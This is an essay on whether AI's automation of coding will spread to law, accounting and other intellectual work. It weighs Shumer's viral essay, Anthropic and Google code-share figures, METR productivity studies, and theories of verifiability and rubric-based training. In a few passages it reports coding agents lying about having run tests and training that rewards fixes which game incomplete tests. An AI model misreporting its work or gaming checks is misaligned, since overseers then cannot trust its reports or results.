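# Will the automation of coding spread to all intellectual work?

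## The claim that coding comes first and everything else follows

Artificial intelligence has changed computer programming faster than it has changed any other kind of office work. At the companies that build the leading AI systems, AI now writes most of the code, while engineers describe what they want, review the results and ask for changes. Many people infer that other intellectual work will go the same way, including almost anything a person can do at a computer, such as legal drafting, accounting, design, visual effects and mathematical research. This inference is called the extrapolation here. People who reject it usually reply that programming is an unusual case, or that complete automation is a marketing slogan of companies that sell AI subscriptions.

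The best-known version of this claim comes from Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant. In February 2026 he posted "Something Big Is Happening", an essay of about 5,000 words, on X as a warning to friends and family outside the industry. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers*, reported more than 55 million views in 24 hours, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later figure of over 80 million. Fortune ran a shortened version, Shumer (2026), *Something big is happening in AI*.

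The releases of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February prompted the essay. Shumer writes that he now describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to finished work. While he is away, the AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through the buttons and changes whatever falls short. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding it and making edits. Others in the field dated the change to about the same time, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

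Shumer generalizes from his own job, and expects people in law, finance, medicine, accounting, consulting, writing, design, analysis and customer service to go through what programmers have just gone through. He writes that the people who build these systems say this will take one to five years. In the original he added that he thought "less" was more likely. Kahn quotes that sentence, but Fortune's version doesn't include it.

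Shumer gives two reasons for expecting other fields to follow coding. The first is that AI companies worked on coding first because building AI takes a great deal of code, and a model that writes good code can help build a better model. He calls this "the strategy that unlocks everything else" in a passage that Fortune also cut but that mickmel reproduces in *AI is improving itself*. Shumer says the same gains then reach other fields, sometimes about a year later. His second reason is that AI is "a general substitute for cognitive work" that improves at everything at once, so a displaced worker who retrains will find it improving at the new job too.

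The essay also contains a timetable, which SeanZoR (2026) includes in a summary posted as *Something Big Is Happening*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Shumer starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which managed tasks of nearly five hours in November 2025, and from a doubling time of about seven months. He concludes that AI will work independently for days within one year and for weeks within two, and will finish month-long projects within three. The arithmetic roughly holds. Three years contain a little over five doublings, which turn five hours into about 175, or a month of full-time work. After two years the result is 54 hours, which is closer to one working week than to several. If the doubling time shrinks to four months, a possibility he also raises, five hours becomes 40 after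 one year and more than 2,500 after three, which is over a year of full-time work. But Kahn describes METR's measure as one of autonomous coding, so extending the forecast to law or design requires a separate argument.

Shumer writes that work that depends on long-standing trust, physical presence, legal responsibility or heavy regulation will take longer to automate, but that these only "buy time". He was more moderate in an interview condensed in TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), where he said the effect depends on the role and the speed of deployment. Junior lawyers are at risk soon, he said, while partners may thrive.

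Readers were sharply divided over Shumer's essay. Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, agreed with it, according to *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026). The technology writer Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thought it a good overview for lay readers. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply that Fortune ran nine days after Shumer's piece, granted that AI now does long and complex tasks at record speed but called most of the rest of the essay irresponsible. Paulo Carvao complained in Forbes that the essay read at times like a sales pitch, since Shumer urges readers to pay for the most advanced tools. The essayist Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, thinks such claims assume that because employers have paid engineers as if they were the most skilled people alive, a machine that can replace engineers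 can replace everybody. That follows only if the jobs that are hard for people are also the ones that are hard for machines.

*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports a forecast by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and runs the team behind it. In January 2026, he said that he had written no code by hand for more than two months and that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, though a company spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%. He expected most of the software industry to reach similar figures in the coming months, and added, "We will then start seeing similar stats for non-coding computer work also." These figures measure the share of the output that AI produces while a person directs it. For an accountant, the equivalent would be the share of spreadsheets and memos that an AI drafts, so a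 high figure would not mean that the accountant was no longer needed.

Cherny repeated the idea in May, calling engineering "an early indicator of what happens everywhere else" in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, though he limited his remark that coding is "solved" to the kind of coding he does himself. By then Anthropic was selling a product based on the same idea, Claude Cowork, a version of Claude Code for non-programmers. Its staff had noticed people using Claude Code for tax returns and other tasks unrelated to programming, and they built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code itself. Cherny names accounting, finance and legal work among its uses. OpenAI followed with its own coding product under the motto "Codex for Everything" (Montalenti, *Programming in 2026*, 2026).

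### How the systems work

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Much of that text is computer code, so the model learns to write code as well as prose. On its own, it can only produce text in reply to text.

A coding agent runs a model in a loop. The model reads files, runs a command, checks the result, decides what to do next and continues towards a goal. To fix a bug, it finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. The loop also works on tasks that people wouldn't call programming. Cherny told Platformer that he asked an early prototype what music he was listening to. The model wrote a few lines of AppleScript, a language he doesn't know, to open his music player, and gave him the answer. The extrapolation from coding to other intellectual work depends in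 good part on how many other tasks can be turned into coding tasks in this way.

The software around the model is called the harness. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and it may run several copies together. Opus 4.6, for example, launched with a feature that lets a team of agents divide up a large project. A harness can bring out abilities that a model already has. Cherny says that when he began Claude Code, he felt that models could do things no existing product let them do. At the start, he says, the tool could run for perhaps 30 seconds before it went wrong. A year and a half later, he had hundreds and sometimes thousands of agents working for five to twenty hours every night. Better models and better harnesses both contributed to that change, and reports of what "AI" can do seldom separate the two.

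After a model has learned from text, companies train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The grader can be a set of automatic tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a human expert or another model. Graders differ widely in cost and reliability. An automatic test can score thousands of attempts at a piece of code without human help, whereas a legal brief needs a reader who knows the law, and two such readers may disagree.

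A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare models with one another and over time. Some benchmarks consist of programming problems, while OpenAI's GDPval consists of professional tasks from law, health care, manufacturing and other fields. A high score shows that a model did well on those tasks under that scoring, but it does not show whether the model would do as well on a client's job.

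### The weak form and the strong form

The claim that automation will spread from coding to other intellectual work has a weak form and a strong form, and people on both sides switch between them. The weak form is that AI will come to do most tasks in most fields. It sets no date, and it leaves room for people who choose the tasks, check the results and take responsibility for them. The strong form is that AI will do nearly all intellectual work at expert quality, without human help, within a few years of coding being automated.

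The weak and strong forms of the claim both appear in Shumer's essay. He claims little more than the weak form when he writes that AI is coming for "significant parts" of any job that happens on a screen. He comes close to the strong form when he writes that he is no longer needed for the technical work of his own job and that everyone else is about to have the same experience. Kahn, one of his critics, accepts the weak form. He predicted in a book that AI would transform knowledge work by 2029, still believes it, and allows that Shumer may be "directionally right", but he disputes full automation on Shumer's dates. AI 2027, a scenario by a group of AI forecasters, goes furthest. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) quotes its prediction that full automation of coding will lead within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task".

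Evidence for the weak form can accumulate for a long time without establishing the strong form. If an AI drafts 95 of every 100 contracts as well as a good lawyer would, it has taken over most of the drafting, but the firm still needs a lawyer who can find the other five.

### The argument in four premises

Neither Shumer nor Cherny sets the reasoning out step by step. Put in order, it needs four premises:

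1. AI has automated coding, or nearly so.
2. The method that automated coding is a general one, and its success did not depend on something peculiar to code.
3. Other intellectual work can take a form that this method can handle, or agents can reach it through code.
4. The gaps that remain in each field will close, on a similar schedule.

In Premise 1, "coding" may mean writing code, or it may mean a software engineer's whole job, which includes talking to users, planning and deciding what is worth building. The conclusion depends on which meaning is used. If AI has taken over only the writing of code, the most that follows for lawyers is that it will take over the writing of briefs.

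The method in premise 2 combines a large language model, reinforcement learning and a harness. Shumer's account of why coding came first bears on this premise. If coding came first because companies chose to begin with it, they can apply the same method to other fields whenever they like. But if it came first because code suits the method unusually well, its early success is much weaker evidence about what comes next.

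Premise 3 includes two routes, and a field needs only one of them. Companies can build the tasks and graders that training requires. Kahn describes AI companies paying millions to firms such as Mercor, which recruit lawyers, accountants and doctors to judge AI output. Or an agent can do the work by writing programs instead, as the prototype did with the music player. Code can produce spreadsheets, web pages and three-dimensional scenes.

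Premise 4 is about time, and its supporters give two separate reasons for it. One is trend lines such as METR's. The other is that they expect AI that writes code to speed up AI research. OpenAI said that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex helped to debug the model's own training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whom Shumer cites, has written that the current generation of AI may be only one or two years from building the next one autonomously. This second reason could support the argument even if premise 2 were false, since automated researchers might find a new method for the fields that the present one handles badly.

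The strong form needs all of these premises, including the schedule. The weak form would still hold on a much slower timetable, and it could hold despite problems with premise 2 if companies were willing to collect examples and graders for one profession after another.

Opponents reject different steps of this argument. Some deny that coding is solved, and point to AI-written code that passes its tests but is inefficient or insecure. Others say that coding differs from other work. Kahn argues that law and medicine have no equivalent of the automatic tests that catch a coding agent's mistakes. Reed argues that a stored program is the work itself, whereas most of what people have written about other jobs only describes them. He writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B". GitHub is the site where programmers keep their code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a young company.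 Still others regard claims of complete automation as marketing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". These objections are independent of one another. Reed's, for example, would stand even if AI took over coding and AI research completely.

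## What it means for coding to be solved

Premise 1 is that AI has automated coding, or nearly so. People who call coding "solved" mean different things by the word, and so do people who deny that it is solved.

An example helps distinguish the meanings of "solved". Suppose an online shop wants returning customers to be able to pay with a saved card in one click. Someone has to decide how the feature should behave, for instance whether it should require a password above a certain amount. Someone writes the code, which sends a request to a payment company to charge the card. Someone tests the code, a colleague reads it, and the shop releases it. After that, someone has to notice if it goes wrong. Suppose that one evening the payment company is slow to reply, and the shop's program treats the delay as a failed payment and sends the request again, so 400 customers pay twice. The shop must then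 find the fault, refund the money and explain what happened.

"Solved" could mean any of four things here:

1. Models score close to full marks on a benchmark of programming tasks. A model receives the shop's code and a description of the feature, and what it writes passes a prepared set of tests.
2. AI writes the code. An engineer decides how the saved card should work and tells the AI what to write, piece by piece if necessary.
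3. AI completes engineering tasks that a person then reviews. The engineer hands over the request, comes back to a finished feature, and either approves it or sends it back.
4. AI does the whole job. It notices that customers give up when they have to type in a card number, proposes saved cards, builds and releases the feature, spots the double charges and corrects them. Nobody at the shop has read the code, and the shop is content to answer for it.

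People often quote evidence for one of these as if it supported a more demanding one.

### Benchmark scores

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, published in 2023 by a group led by Princeton researchers. Its tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The model gets the project's code as it stood at the time, and tests check the changes it makes. The best model in 2023 solved about 2% of the tasks. By late 2025 the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked for fairness. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on that subset in February 2026 because it found that many of the tasks models still failed had faulty tests, and that models had been trained on some of the solutions.

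A code change can pass its tests and still be one that a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, would reject. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests. They would have turned down roughly half, for reasons that included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. The changes came from models of 2024 and 2025, so the proportion is probably lower now. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far AI research has been automated in practice, and they propose metrics that track automation directly.

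The shop's tests would check that the charge goes through and the order arrives. They would catch the double payment only if the person who wrote them had thought about a slow reply.

### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic has published the most figures on who writes its code. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its production codebase, the code its products run on. By the second quarter of 2026, The Decoder reports, Claude wrote more than 80% of it, and the company's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included. The latest figure is for September 2026, when Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to the codebase, according to the papers for Anthropic's stock-market listing, as summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

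The share of Google's new code that AI generates has risen similarly, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% since then, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google and Anthropic use different models, so the trend is probably not unique to Anthropic. Both companies sell coding tools, which gives them a reason to overstate their figures. But investors can sue a company that misstates a figure in a securities filing, so the filing deserves more trust than a post on X.

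These shares are hard to compare. If the September figure counts scripts and experiments, as the 90% estimate for the second quarter did, Claude's share may have barely changed since January, when Anthropic's spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%. Cherny still puts it higher than Anthropic does. According to *The Future of Software Development*, a written summary of an interview with him, he said that no manually written code remains anywhere in the company.

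The volume of code has changed far more than the share. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third quarter. Either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a few months or the two figures count different things. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures volume rather than quality. The same warning must apply even more strongly to the 45-fold figure.

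Claude's share of "over 90%" doesn't establish that Anthropic's engineers write less code by hand than they used to. Total output is 45 times the old level, so if they still typed as much as in 2024, when they wrote nearly all the code, Claude's share would be 44 parts in 45, or about 98%. They almost certainly do write less, but the evidence for that is what engineers report about their own days.

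The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much direction the AI needed. An engineer who dictates a payment feature function by function and one who requests it in a single sentence would both report that AI wrote 100% of the code.

### Tasks that a person steers and reviews

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, comes closer to measuring who completes the work. It assesses how far AI has automated Google DeepMind's own research and development. Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to them, even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code. AI completed the remaining one in eight or so without such help.

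The 88% covers steering that ranges from one clarifying sentence by an engineer to a day of rewriting. It shows that people are still involved, but it is a poor guide to how much human work remains. The lab also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its research and development. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

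Cherny does about as little hand-steering as anyone has described. He measures his output in pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a programmer proposes to add to the shared code. In January he reported 22 on one day and 27 on another, according to Fortune (2026). His record since then is 150 in a day. Someone reviewing all 150 over ten hours would have four minutes for each, which isn't enough to read a substantial change carefully.

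So AI has to do most of the reading as well. In a conference interview in June, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code*, Cherny said that reviewing became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude had taken over the writing. A team of Claude instances with different personas now reviews each pull request, and a human approves the result. Cherny said that the reviewers catch "pretty much every bug", though Lichtenberg notes that "pretty much" is an important qualification. He also said that in most Claude Code sessions, the prompts come from another Claude.

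Cherny limits "solved" to his own work, and in February 2026 he said that he still checked the code. Munis (2026), in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*, quotes him as saying, "I don't think we're at the point where you can be totally hands-off". He was thinking especially of programs that many people use, which have to be correct and safe. In the later interview he named complex codebases and niche languages as areas where AI is still catching up.

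His own project falls well within those limits. The Claude Code team wrote it in TypeScript and React, two of the most widely used tools for building applications, because they are among the tools the models know best. A bank whose payment system runs on 40 years of COBOL could not choose its language to suit the models.

At the June conference, Cherny showcased a harder project. Jared Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the language Zig into Rust in six days. Cherny estimated that a team of engineers would have needed about a year. Lichtenberg cautions that Sumner was the best possible person to supervise the job, since he created Bun and knows it better than anyone. A rewrite is also easier to check than most projects because an agent can compare the new program with the old one, whereas the shop has no old version of its payment feature to check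 against.

Outside the AI companies, supervising AI coding tools seemed to take much more work, at least early in the year. In the New York Times article *A.I. Isn't Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet*, Metz (2026) drew on interviews with more than 50 researchers, programmers, security experts and others, and concluded that code generators still required extensive oversight. In his main example, Perry Metzger, who has programmed since the 1970s, and a partner used OpenAI's Codex to build an online word processor in two days. Metzger thought this would have taken them at least two months by hand, but said they had to watch the system closely and devise ways of testing what it wrote. Most of the experts Metz consulted expected the tools to replace junior programmers, and compared using them to delegating work to someone still learning the trade.

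The usual reply to Metz's sceptics was that the flaws were temporary and that the newest systems had already fixed many of them. That has proved partly right, since Cherny's agents now do reviews that he was doing himself in February. But Google DeepMind's 88% figure dates from eight months after Metz's article, and the lab had strong reasons and ample resources to hand over more to AI.

### Answering for software in operation

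Alex Ewerlöf, a software engineer who builds products on language models, argues against calling coding solved. In *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), he grants that AI has made code much cheaper to create, but says anyone who has run software at scale knows that most of the cost comes later, in maintenance, reliability and security. He also thinks that AI still gets wrong what code is supposed to do, and that the people most confident in AI are those who don't read its output.

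Ewerlöf lists the kinds of software whose code nobody strictly needs to read: personal tools, demonstrations that an idea can work, throwaway automation whose results a person can check at a glance, and programs meant to do harm. Mistakes in the first three do little damage. Most software that companies pay engineers to build is different. In health care, finance or aviation, a mistake can lose money or kill people, and someone has to be accountable for it. An AI can't be fined or imprisoned, so the one held accountable is always a person, and he holds that people can't take responsibility for what they don't understand.

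He thinks how closely an engineer should read the code depends on how many people a failure would hurt, whether it would spread, and how soon someone would notice. By that standard, engineers should read the shop's payment code closely, because a bug that charges customers twice would affect everyone who pays that evening, and the shop may learn of it from their complaints.

Moltbook is a real example of the failure he has in mind. Matt Schlicht built this social network for AI agents with the help of an AI agent, and within days thousands of bots were chatting on it. Security experts then found a hole that had exposed the private information of the thousands of people who ran the bots. Visitors could see that the site worked, but the hole was in a part that nobody had examined.

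Ewerlöf's essay reached second place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and drew 476 comments in its first days, which he describes as overwhelmingly positive. Programmers have an interest in his being right, so their approval isn't strong evidence. His argument also has a weak step, because people often answer for things they don't understand. The shop already depends on the payment company's software, which none of its staff has ever read, and an airline's chief executive answers for engines that he couldn't repair. This is tolerable because someone understands the thing, or because it has worked for a long time. If nobody has read a piece of AI-written code, nobody understands it, and whether such code can build up a long record of working is an open question that would take years to settle.

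Cherny agrees with much of what Ewerlöf says about where the cost lies. He said in June that once Claude had taken over writing and review, the next bottlenecks were maintainability and security. Anthropic responded with more automation, using Claude routines that keep improving the codebase and a product that scans it for vulnerabilities on a schedule. The two men disagree about whether such routines are good enough. Ewerlöf points to flaws in the Claude Code source, which Anthropic accidentally leaked, and to frequent problems reported on the company's public status page. Neither is strong evidence, since he doesn't compare them with the record of hand-written software under similar growth in demand.

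Agents have also begun to help decide what to build. Claude scans bug reports, posts on X and internal messages for ideas, and Cherny said that on many mornings he wakes to find pull requests that it came up with on its own, checked and illustrated with screenshots. This works partly because Claude Code's users are programmers who publicly write down what is wrong with it, while the shop's customers mostly leave without complaining. Cherny still describes the human part of his job as talking to users and working out what to make.

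### Whether developers work faster

If AI completed most engineering tasks, one would expect teams to produce working software much faster. In the best-known attempt to measure this, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR ran the study in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on large projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the saving had been 20%.

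The trial used models from early 2025, so its result is out of date. It is still useful for showing that the developers overestimated their speed by nearly 40 percentage points. Most claims about coding with AI, including Metzger's two months and Cherny's year, compare a measured time with a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI. An error as large as the one METR found could make a modest slowdown look like a gain, but it couldn't explain the difference between two months and two days, so Metzger surely did work much faster. He was building something new, while METR's developers were making small changes to old projects, many of them over a million lines long.

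METR repeated its trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time to finish tasks with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less time, an estimate that was also compatible with no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers refused tasks that they might have to do without AI, which removed the tasks where AI helps most. Their refusal is some evidence that AI was helping them, but developers also believed it was helping in 2025, when it was slowing them down.

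Two studies at Carnegie Mellon University followed developers over several months and looked at quality as well as speed. Metz reports that both found a short-term gain in speed and a decline in code quality, which typically slows a project later. Supporters of AI coding tools dismissed the studies because they hadn't covered the latest systems. That is a fair complaint, but any study of long-term effects will cover models that companies have since replaced.

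Coding is only part of the work of building software, which partly explains why the gains in these experiments are so much smaller than the 45-fold rise in code. Suppose the payment feature takes ten days, three for writing code and seven for deciding, testing, reviewing and releasing. If AI cuts the writing time to zero, the feature still takes seven days, and the shop works about 1.4 times as fast. Larger gains have to come from shortening the other seven days. Cherny describes Anthropic as working through those one bottleneck at a time. Google DeepMind found that its research had not sped up overall, despite all the AI-written code, which is what one would expect if the lab hasn't got far with those bottlenecks.

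### The meaning that the evidence supports

Current evidence supports the claim that AI completes engineering tasks that a person specifies and checks. The evidence is strongest for low-stakes new programs in common languages and weaker for old, tangled systems. In some cases at Anthropic, the person only approves work that other copies of Claude have reviewed. Few other organisations have shown that they can work this way, although Cherny says Anthropic uses the same models as its customers and differs mainly in how it organises the work.

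An engineer at the shop could hand over the saved-card feature and reasonably expect working code, with tests, the same day. She should still ask what happens when the payment company doesn't reply. Cherny said in February 2026 that in "a year or two" it would no longer matter whether engineers understood such things, so his forecast can first be tested in 2027. Premise 1 is true of writing code at the companies that have gone furthest and, with supervision, of many engineering tasks, but not yet of the software engineer's whole job.

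## Why coding was automated first

Premise 2 is that the method behind AI coding will work as well elsewhere. Whether that is true depends on why coding was automated first. People usually give one or more of five reasons.

### Five explanations

Code is easy to check. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects badly formed code, and tests show whether the code that compiles does its job. *6 Reasons Why Programming Is Especially Exposed to AI Automation* (Sawicki, 2026) argues that a model can therefore make mistakes and try again without anyone looking at the output, whereas a skilled person still has to approve the work of a journalist or an artist.

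Public code is also abundant, and as Reed argued, it is the work itself and not a description of the work. The supply of examples does seem to matter, since Cherny named niche programming languages as an area where AI lags, even though their compilers check code as strictly as those of popular languages. But the internet holds far more prose than code, and many courts publish their judgments, so if abundance alone decided the order, we would expect journalism and legal drafting to have been automated before programming.

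Programmers build the coding agents and were the first to buy them. They notice a fault within minutes and know how to describe it. Kahn observes that the keenest users work alone or at young AI companies, without old systems or compliance departments to slow them down. Sawicki adds that most programmers need no licence, have little direct contact with clients, and rarely sign decisions they could be punished for. All this helps explain why programmers adopted AI so quickly, but not why the models were good enough to be worth adopting.

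Shumer says the laboratories automated coding first because they wanted AI that would speed up AI research. Karpathy gives this some support. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him arguing that a model's abilities depend on whatever the laboratories "happen to put into the mix". The example there is chess, at which OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shumer's explanation accounts for where the companies put their effort, but not for whether the same effort would have worked as well on contracts.

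Finally, programmers can undo mistakes. They keep earlier versions of their code, so an agent can work on a copy, ruin it and start again. But restoring the code doesn't reverse what the program has already done. If an online shop's program charges 400 customers twice, the shop can restore yesterday's code in a minute, but it still has to send 400 refunds.

These explanations overlap, and more than one of them is probably true. But they put different fields next in line:

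| Why coding came first | Likely to go next | Likely to lag |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can check the result | Mathematics, chip layout, scheduling | Strategy, marketing, fiction |
| Public examples are abundant | General writing, translation, illustration | Work that firms keep private, such as deal-making |
| Programmers build and buy the tools | Data analysis, IT support, web design | Hospitals, courts, large banks |
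| Laboratories wanted faster AI research | AI research, then whatever they choose to pay for | Fields too small to be worth the expense |
| People can undo mistakes | Drafts, mock-ups, spreadsheets | Medical treatment, court filings, live trading |

### What makes a task checkable

Of the five, checkability has the most developed theory behind it. Karpathy's *Verifiability* compares today's AI with the computers of the 1980s. It argues that the best guide to which jobs computers would take then was whether someone could specify the task as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. The best guide now is whether someone can check the result, because a model can practise a task if its results can be checked. Karpathy gives three conditions for the environment, the software setting in which the model practises. It has to be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient,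 so that the model can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score any attempt.

He expects AI to improve rapidly, possibly past the best human experts, at tasks that meet these conditions, such as mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers. He says creative and strategic work lags, along with work that depends on context and common sense. For that work, AI has to learn by imitation, or companies have to hope, "fingers crossed", that skill gained elsewhere will generalize. Rapid progress in mathematics is some evidence for his view over the rival explanations, because mathematicians are a tiny market but a program can check a calculation, or a proof written in a formal language.

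Jason Wei, an AI researcher, makes a bolder claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
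- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- The score can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks include hardly any tasks that could have counted against his "law", which is better treated as a rule of thumb. It also doesn't cover tasks that are hard to check, which AI might still learn more slowly or by another route.

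Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, which matters a great deal for the fields after coding. Reading a stranger's code to see whether it is right is tedious, but thorough tests, once written, can check any number of solutions. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the simpler example of a reader clicking on a web address from a model to see whether it is real.

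In *AI Came for the Coders. Understanding Why Tells Us Who's Next*, Peake (2026), a software engineer with a degree in poetry, separates two questions that Wei's list combines. One is whether a machine can grade the work, and the other is whether people agree on what is valuable. For software, the answer to both is yes. Peake says that people agree on the value of parenting but no machine can grade it, and that a machine can produce a grade for poetry but people don't agree on what the grade should reward.

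### One round of training on a bug and on a brief

The company that trains the model could turn the shop's double-charging bug into a training task. It would start with a copy of the shop's code from before anyone fixed the bug, then add a test that imitates a payment company taking 40 seconds to reply and counts the charges. A repair passes only if there is exactly one charge. The company would also run the shop's older tests, in case the repair breaks something else.

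The model now makes, say, 16 attempts, each in its own copy of the code. The tests take a few seconds to run. Suppose four attempts pass and score 1, while twelve fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above it and each failing attempt is 0.25 below. The training algorithm then slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to write what it wrote in the four passing attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the twelve failing ones. (This is a simplified account of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below.) The company deletes the 16 copies and moves on to the next bug without anyone having read the code.

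Even here, the grader misses some errors. An attempt that stops the program from ever resending a request would pass the new test, but a customer whose payment really had failed would then lose the order. Unless an older test covers that case, training rewards a bad repair. Kahn also notes that coding agents sometimes lie about having run their tests.

Suppose next that the shop sues the payment company for the cost of the refunds, and the model must write a brief arguing that the contract makes the company liable for slow replies. This task meets the first two of Karpathy's conditions. The case file is text, so the model can always start again, and it can write 16 drafts in minutes.

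The scoring step fails because a court would rule on only one brief, perhaps a year later, and the ruling would also depend on the other side's brief and the judge. The other 15 drafts would never get a score. Software could check that the cited cases exist and that the brief fits the page limit, but a model trained only on those checks would learn to write short briefs with real citations, whether or not they were persuasive.

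A lawyer could read the drafts instead. At half an hour each, 16 drafts take a full working day, for one adjustment on one case. A published medical experiment used about 20,000 questions with 16 answers to each. On that scale, one pass through the training set would require reading 320,000 drafts, which would take 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work. At $95 an hour, roughly the average that Mercor gives for the experts on its platform, the reading would cost about $15 million. A large AI company could pay that, but the delay would be a bigger problem, because each round of training can't begin until the lawyers have finished scoring the previous one.

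The legal brief has one advantage over the bug fix in that a lawyer can rank 16 drafts from best to worst, while tests only separate fixes that pass from those that fail.

### Kahn's objection and the experts' checklists

Kahn bases his case against Shumer on this difference. Very bad code won't compile, and unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time, catch much of the bad code that does compile. An agent can also start other agents to look for security holes or criticise inefficiency. All of this happens in virtual environments, so companies can automate the training at scale. By contrast, Kahn writes, there are "no compilers for law", no unit tests for a medical treatment plan, and no definitive way to measure a marketing campaign before consumers have seen it. Even on OpenAI's GDPval, human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and the automated grader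 agreed with them 66% of the time. He concludes that most businesses can't hand over work if the checker may be wrong a third of the time.

That conclusion applies more strongly to using AI than to training it. A client gets one brief, so a one-in-three chance that the check has failed is too high. Training uses thousands of comparisons. If a grader picks the better of two drafts 66% of the time and errs at random, training will still move in the right direction, only more slowly. This depends heavily on the errors being random.

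The usual reply to Kahn is to do for law what test-writers did for code. An expert first writes a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer to a particular task must contain, with a weight for each item. A model then reads each draft and marks each item yes or no. For the shop's brief, the rubric might give 1.0 for quoting the clause on response times, 1.0 for dealing with the clause that limits liability, 0.9 for avoiding overruled cases, 0.7 for showing that the delay caused the refunds, and 0.3 for stating on the first page how much money the shop wants. A draft that does everything except deal with the liability clause earns 2.9 points out of 3.9, a score of 0.74. The lawyer spends a few hours writing the rubric once, and the model can then score any number of drafts.

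AI companies are spending heavily on expert judgment of this kind. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hire experts part-time through Mercor, which has tens of thousands of them under contract and reached a valuation of $10 billion in three years. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that its competitor Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, earns nearly $1 billion a year before costs from the same business. The buyers evidently think that expert judgment can substitute for a compiler, though their spending doesn't show that they are right.

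### Training with rubrics

The medical experiment with 20,000 questions comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data. They point out that a test suite is a special case of their method, a rubric with a single item that a program checks. To try the general case, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They evaluated it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

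In one comparison, a model trained on a single overall mark from 1 to 10 for each answer scored 23.9% on HealthBench, while a model trained on rubrics scored 35.9%. Another model had written those rubrics after seeing a good answer to each question. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well, at 34.8%, but rubrics a model wrote without seeing a good answer reached only 32.0%. So companies may need experts to supply good answers more than to write rubrics.

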